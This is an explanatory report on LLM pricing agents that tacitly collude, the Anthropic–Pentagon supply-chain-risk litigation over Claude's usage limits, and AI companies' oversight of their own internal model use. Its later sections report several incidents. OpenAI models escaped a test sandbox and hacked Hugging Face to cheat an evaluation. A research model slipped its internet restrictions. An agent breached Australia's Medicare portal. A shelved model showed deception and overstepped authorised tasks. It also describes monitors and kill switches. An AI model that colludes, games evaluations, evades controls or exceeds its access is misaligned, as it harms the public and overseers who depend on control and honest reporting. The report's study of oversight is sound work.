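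Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used nearly the same market, which makes the incentive easy to calculate. In one version, each unit costs $1 to supply. If the two firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = 100 × exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (1 + exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂))).

If the two firms competed for a single round, both would charge about $1.47 and earn about $22 each. At $1.92, the price a monopolist would choose for both products, each would earn about $34. One firm could then cut its price to $1.66 and earn $41, while the other's profit fell to $20. But if its rival retaliated and both charged $1.47 in the next round, the firm would earn $12 less than if both had stayed at $1.92, which outweighs the $7 it had gained. An algorithm that values future profit can therefore learn to keep charging the high price.

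Q-learning had practical drawbacks for sellers because it needs long training and competitors can exploit it. Language models don't need that training because developers have already trained them for general use. Fish and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices as competitors in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received all prices from the last 100 rounds along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was software.

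The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The first set led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. A seller could easily choose that wording without realising that it might affect competition.

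Fish and colleagues also examined why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers restarted the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of a cause than the sentence counts. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also held with the newer model GPT-5.2.

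Not every algorithm behaves this way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a more competitive market, in which the cheaper of two identical products wins every customer. They tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms over ten million rounds. Prices ended near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, and in five of the seven with it. Two copies of UCB kept prices almost at the maximum. Calvano and colleagues' result is therefore possible, but it depends on the learning method and the market.

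Language models could keep prices high even in this market, depending on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round often kept prices high together. Agents that received summaries and updated only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. Against slower standard algorithms, these agents earned more by charging less, so customers can also benefit when a seller adopts a language model.

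Evidence from real shops is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They could not observe which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted, and the rise was 28% in a 2020 version of the study. The pattern suggests weaker competition, but it does not show whether independent algorithms had learned to avoid price cuts or stations had used the same supplier.

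A court can question RealPage about its data and its contracts with landlords. When two sellers use independent algorithms, there may be no such company or contract to examine. Each seller gave its own software a lawful instruction, and neither agreed to anything. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A company should understand its pricing software, but understanding it does not make a price the company set alone an agreement with a competitor.

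Regulators could instead make rules about deployment. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover an agent's market information and method of setting prices, as well as its instructions and underlying model, because all of these affect the outcome. A rule restricting one seller's access to competitors' prices would not have been enough in one of their mixed markets. An agent that could see its rival's prices set a high price, and an agent that could not see them learned to charge slightly less, so prices stayed above cost. Restricting every seller's access could also hurt customers, because a shop that cannot see a rival's lower price has less reason to beat it.

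## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

The US Department of Defense, an Anthropic customer, wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One federal court struck down the first designation in August, and another upheld the second in September.

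### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together without much trouble. Judge Rita Lin recounts their undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

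In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

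Two episodes made the Pentagon suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone the company for permission to make an exception. He called this a demand for "an approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive talking to another Pentagon supplier questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

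Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while compelling its supply implied that the government needed it.

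Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. The formal papers followed on 3 March, but on the morning of 4 March Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

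### What the designation does

The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It was the first time the government had publicly designated a US company under these laws, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. The laws overlap but define the risk differently.

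| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Possible reach | The military's national security systems | The Pentagon's information technology, and possibly civilian agencies after a further review |
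| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Suppose a company writes radar software for the Pentagon and also sells a weather app. Under the FASCSA exclusion, its engineers cannot use Claude for the radar contract but can use it for the app. Under section 3252, they could have used an ordinary Claude licence for both, based on government lawyers' statements to the California court reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

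National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the usual contract clause bars excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", which may or may not cover back-office systems such as a contractor's payroll software. Some contractors may avoid the question by dropping Claude everywhere.

Hegseth's announcement on 27 February went much further than either law. He declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, so the radar company would have had to stop using Claude for its weather app too. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this.

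### The California ruling

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Lin had to decide whether it could also punish Anthropic, and on most of the company's claims she ruled that it could not.

Lin relied mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from retaliating against people for speaking on public matters. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years without the Pentagon identifying any supply-chain risk, and the first mention of one came after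 the dispute became public.

The memo also contained a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before accepting. The government had not given Anthropic a chance to explain this beforehand, so Lin also found a breach of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

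She held that section 3252 did not apply to the company in any case, because Congress wrote it for covert sabotage by adversaries, and openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and he had not done so.

At the hearing, a government lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked about ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin wrote that precedent had already established that doing so would be unconstitutional.

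### The appeals court's ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under FASCSA. They read "manipulate" broadly enough to include open and well-meant changes. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and in their view this manipulates how Claude works. Katsas accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", as quoted by RedState, but considered the motive irrelevant.

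The two disputed restrictions were contract terms, which could not themselves stop Claude from doing anything. The judges were concerned that Anthropic might enforce them through training. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might then "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the contract gave Anthropic a formal right to limit the Pentagon, while training could give it some real authority over what happened in the field.

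The judges cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. That case is weak evidence about a version adapted for national security. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter this version after deployment. The judges still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

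Testing cannot remove that risk. If a new model wrongly refused one military request in 50,000, and the Pentagon tried 10,000 requests before deployment, it would have about an 82% chance of seeing no wrongful refusals. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But competitors' models are black boxes too, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. Anthropic stood out because it had announced what it did not want its model to do.

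The judges also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted. They found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that it had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years and kept negotiating. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Both could be right, since the Pentagon may have cared a great deal about the term without believing that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The majority read FASCSA as not requiring such a belief. But a dispute over a military contract hardly explains why Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude, and that order was part of Lin's case.

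The majority considered whether milder measures would have worked and accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor with lawful restrictions must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

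National Law Review gives an example that supports her. A company that sells software by subscription can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, so under the majority's reading the government could call the company a risk because it might "deny" access. Hegseth or a successor would still have to determine that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. This requirement protects suppliers only if courts examine the determination closely, and the majority largely deferred to Hegseth.

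On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers nearly every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The FASCSA exclusion remains in force until the full court takes the case.

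Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly than the court records do. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order lists only the two restrictions. RedState, whose coverage favours the administration, reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

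### Whether a supplier should limit an army

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to fund it, but the public has no such power over Amodei. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon's case is also practical. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would need to know whose model was inside each system before giving an order. A company also sees too little of an operation to judge whether an exception is justified, and an officer under attack may have no time to ask for one.

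Amodei accepted much of this. In his February statement he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He maintained that Anthropic could decline to supply a product for two purposes, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A brake manufacturer may refuse to sell its brakes for 40-tonne lorries if it doubts they will hold, even though the haulage company is entitled to decide where its lorries go. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it had some basis for judging which tasks the model could not do reliably.

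That argument depends on the state of the technology. If later tests showed that a model could identify targets more reliably than soldiers do, Anthropic would have to rely on its moral objection instead. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) offers a legal basis for that objection. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden argues that the Pentagon was likewise asking Anthropic to create new models that would carry out surveillance and autonomous warfare. This reasoning applies better to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act than to the designation, since a company that loses contracts has not been forced to build anything. A court might also doubt that a targeting model expresses its developer's views the way a website does.

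The democratic argument also has a gap, because much military and intelligence work is secret and voters cannot judge a surveillance programme they have never heard of. A supplier's refusal may be one of the few objections to secret uses that reaches the public.

In principle, both sides could have had what they wanted if the Pentagon had bought its AI elsewhere. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that an ordinary cancellation would not be enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that normal procurement rules already seemed to cover it.

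### What rival suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Under his January order, any company that wanted a new AI contract had to accept the "any lawful use" clause or persuade him to make an exception.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the deal included some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei was describing a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost, so his memo is not good evidence of what OpenAI's contract permits. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

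If only one supplier refuses, it therefore changes who provides the system more than what the military can do. It might still delay a use the military wants if its model is better than the alternatives. Hegseth's own praise for Claude's "exquisite capabilities" suggests that the military lost something by switching.

### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

Without a supplier's veto, the limits on autonomous weapons come from the law and the Pentagon's own rules. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of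 force".

The word "appropriate" leaves room for interpretation. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that human judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any air-defence radar it finds within a ten-kilometre square during the next half hour. The commander may have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, even though the drone picked each radar itself and no person approved the individual strikes.

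The 2023 version of the directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can also revise the directive without asking Congress. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore has no promise that a human will approve each target, and Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare would have been stricter than the directive.

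### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had six months to phase out the model, so it could keep using it, and CNBC reported that it did so to support operations in Iran, according to Freedom Bunker. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

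One of these tools was Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had approved them all, the approvals would have meant very little. But twenty officers working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each target, and planners may have prepared many targets before the war. The rate is a reason to ask how carefully people checked the targets, but it isn't enough to answer that question.

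One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The cause is much less certain. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. If the intelligence was outdated, an officer could have checked Maven's output against the file and found that they agreed, even though both were wrong. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

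Whoever approved the strike could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a target list that others compiled. To avoid that, an investigation would have to establish who supplied the intelligence, who ignored the warnings and who set the pace. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His answer is consistent with the evidence in the California case, where Anthropic showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. That evidence helped the company prove that it could not interfere with an operation. But without seeing the prompts, Anthropic also could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping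 to the two restrictions, even if Hegseth had agreed to them.

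## How AI companies decide what to hand to their own models

Anthropic could set limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude because the Pentagon was a customer. When Anthropic or OpenAI uses its own models internally, it is both developer and deployer and needs nobody else's permission. Both companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so a mistake in what they delegate internally can also affect everyone who uses those later models.

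### What the companies already delegate

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

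Someone still has to check the code. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day checking 100 lines, or 36 seconds per line. Checking 800 lines in the same hour would leave 4.5 seconds per line. Anthropic has therefore delegated some of the checking too, and an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. When the company tested the reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on Claude's website.

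Anthropic also gives Claude research to do. In April 2026 it asked a group of Claude agents to work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

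Some of this work requires access to the company's computers. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says people still set the goals, and Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out.

The newest estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If both estimates are right, Anthropic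 would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period without AI's contribution to the speedup.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, and some estimated that the latest model made them 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. Staff also told METR that research still advances mainly through AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous work.

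### Who signs off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets up a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical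 cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed Astra's development.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since added regular Risk Reports, which outside reviewers can examine.

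Anthropic also judges whether its models have reached its policy's thresholds, and METR has questioned one such judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after the November assessment, writing that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to the assessment by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy.

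The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an unusual check on Anthropic's leaders. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and were to gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. Those directors could replace a chief executive who delegated recklessly. But the trustees do not approve individual training runs or internal uses of models, so they would have to learn of a problem before they could act on it. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

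### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is one of the few laws that deal directly with AI companies' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will evade oversight there. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

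The threshold for catastrophic risk is high, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not require the company to ask anyone for permission. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, though a state lawsuit might do more damage to their reputations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. According to this document, OpenAI's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An OpenAI employee may therefore have to check a planned use against two definitions. Several bills in the US Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models.

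### Shelving a model and stopping a run

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. Reuters quoted safety chief Saachi Jain as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it had needed more time to meet its standards.

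This is good evidence that the company will give up a launch date, since it can lose customers by delaying. It is weaker evidence about internal use, because shelving a product does not by itself stop a company's researchers from working with the model. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

In another episode, in September, a research model running inside OpenAI found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as admitting "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

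OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which must authorise a research job before a model can produce output for it. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If Control Room fails, it blocks every job.

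The 35 seconds start only after the decision, so Control Room would not have prevented the confusion in September. Part of OpenAI's answer is to delegate that decision too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that another AI model monitors the model in training and can order Control Room to stop a job. This is a sensible use of delegation, because a needless stop wastes some computing time, while missing a necessary one could do much more harm. But it works only for behaviour that the monitor recognises.

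### The breach in Australia

News of an internal failure can take months to reach the people it affects. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

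SB 53 would probably not have helped. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Neither clearly fits a breach with minor effects. Even if one did, OpenAI would have had to notify California officials, not the Australian government.

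By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta referred to 80 incidents and accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The two counts may use different definitions, and no court has yet examined Bonta's. A judge in the lawsuit can at least compel OpenAI to produce its records, as Judge McMahon did with the US government in the humanities grants case.

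### The three dismissed researchers

Outsiders also learn about internal failures from employees. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

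Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that, by Korbak's account, OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three fired researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

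Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a real reason to control who receives its secrets even when a researcher has one to tell an evaluator more than the rules allow. An outsider who hasn't seen the messages cannot tell which reason mattered more in this case.

SB 53 gives such employees limited protection. It covers certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, even those the company has invited in.

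### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies agreed during the autumn to give more outsiders access. Anthropic gave its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Both companies had also promised outside assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between companies and the US government.

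Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October and OpenAI followed on 16 November. The terms differ a lot.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
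| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, to test whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI must confirm anything learned from employees, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and some of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
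| METR, at OpenAI | Behaviour and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research says OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Assessors can also explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the agreement.

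Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access in this pilot is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff have six weeks, and OpenAI had to approve each person. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more information, but Transluce will publish those requests and say which ones OpenAI refused.

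Apollo's six assessors may speak freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages either. She values talking to employees because they point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

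Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not have the final say over much of what an investigation covers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of credible assessors. One of them, Transluce, can take a dispute past management to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its report without redactions. In Bovens's terms, the assessors can question and judge the company but cannot impose consequences. The committee might impose them if its members are willing to overrule the executives they oversee.

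Anthropic's terms are more generous, but METR's November assessment of the company shows how much a developer can remove when it has the right to redact. METR worked there from August to October, reviewing unreleased results and interviewing staff. It was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The assessment began before the October arrangement and was separate from it, so METR's first report under the new terms will be a better test of whether redactions are in fact narrow.

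Like the engineers, assessors are under pressure from the volume of work. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong.

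### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to stop training new models, and staff were debating whether future models should stay inside the companies. The sources were anonymous, so the report is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees take each side.

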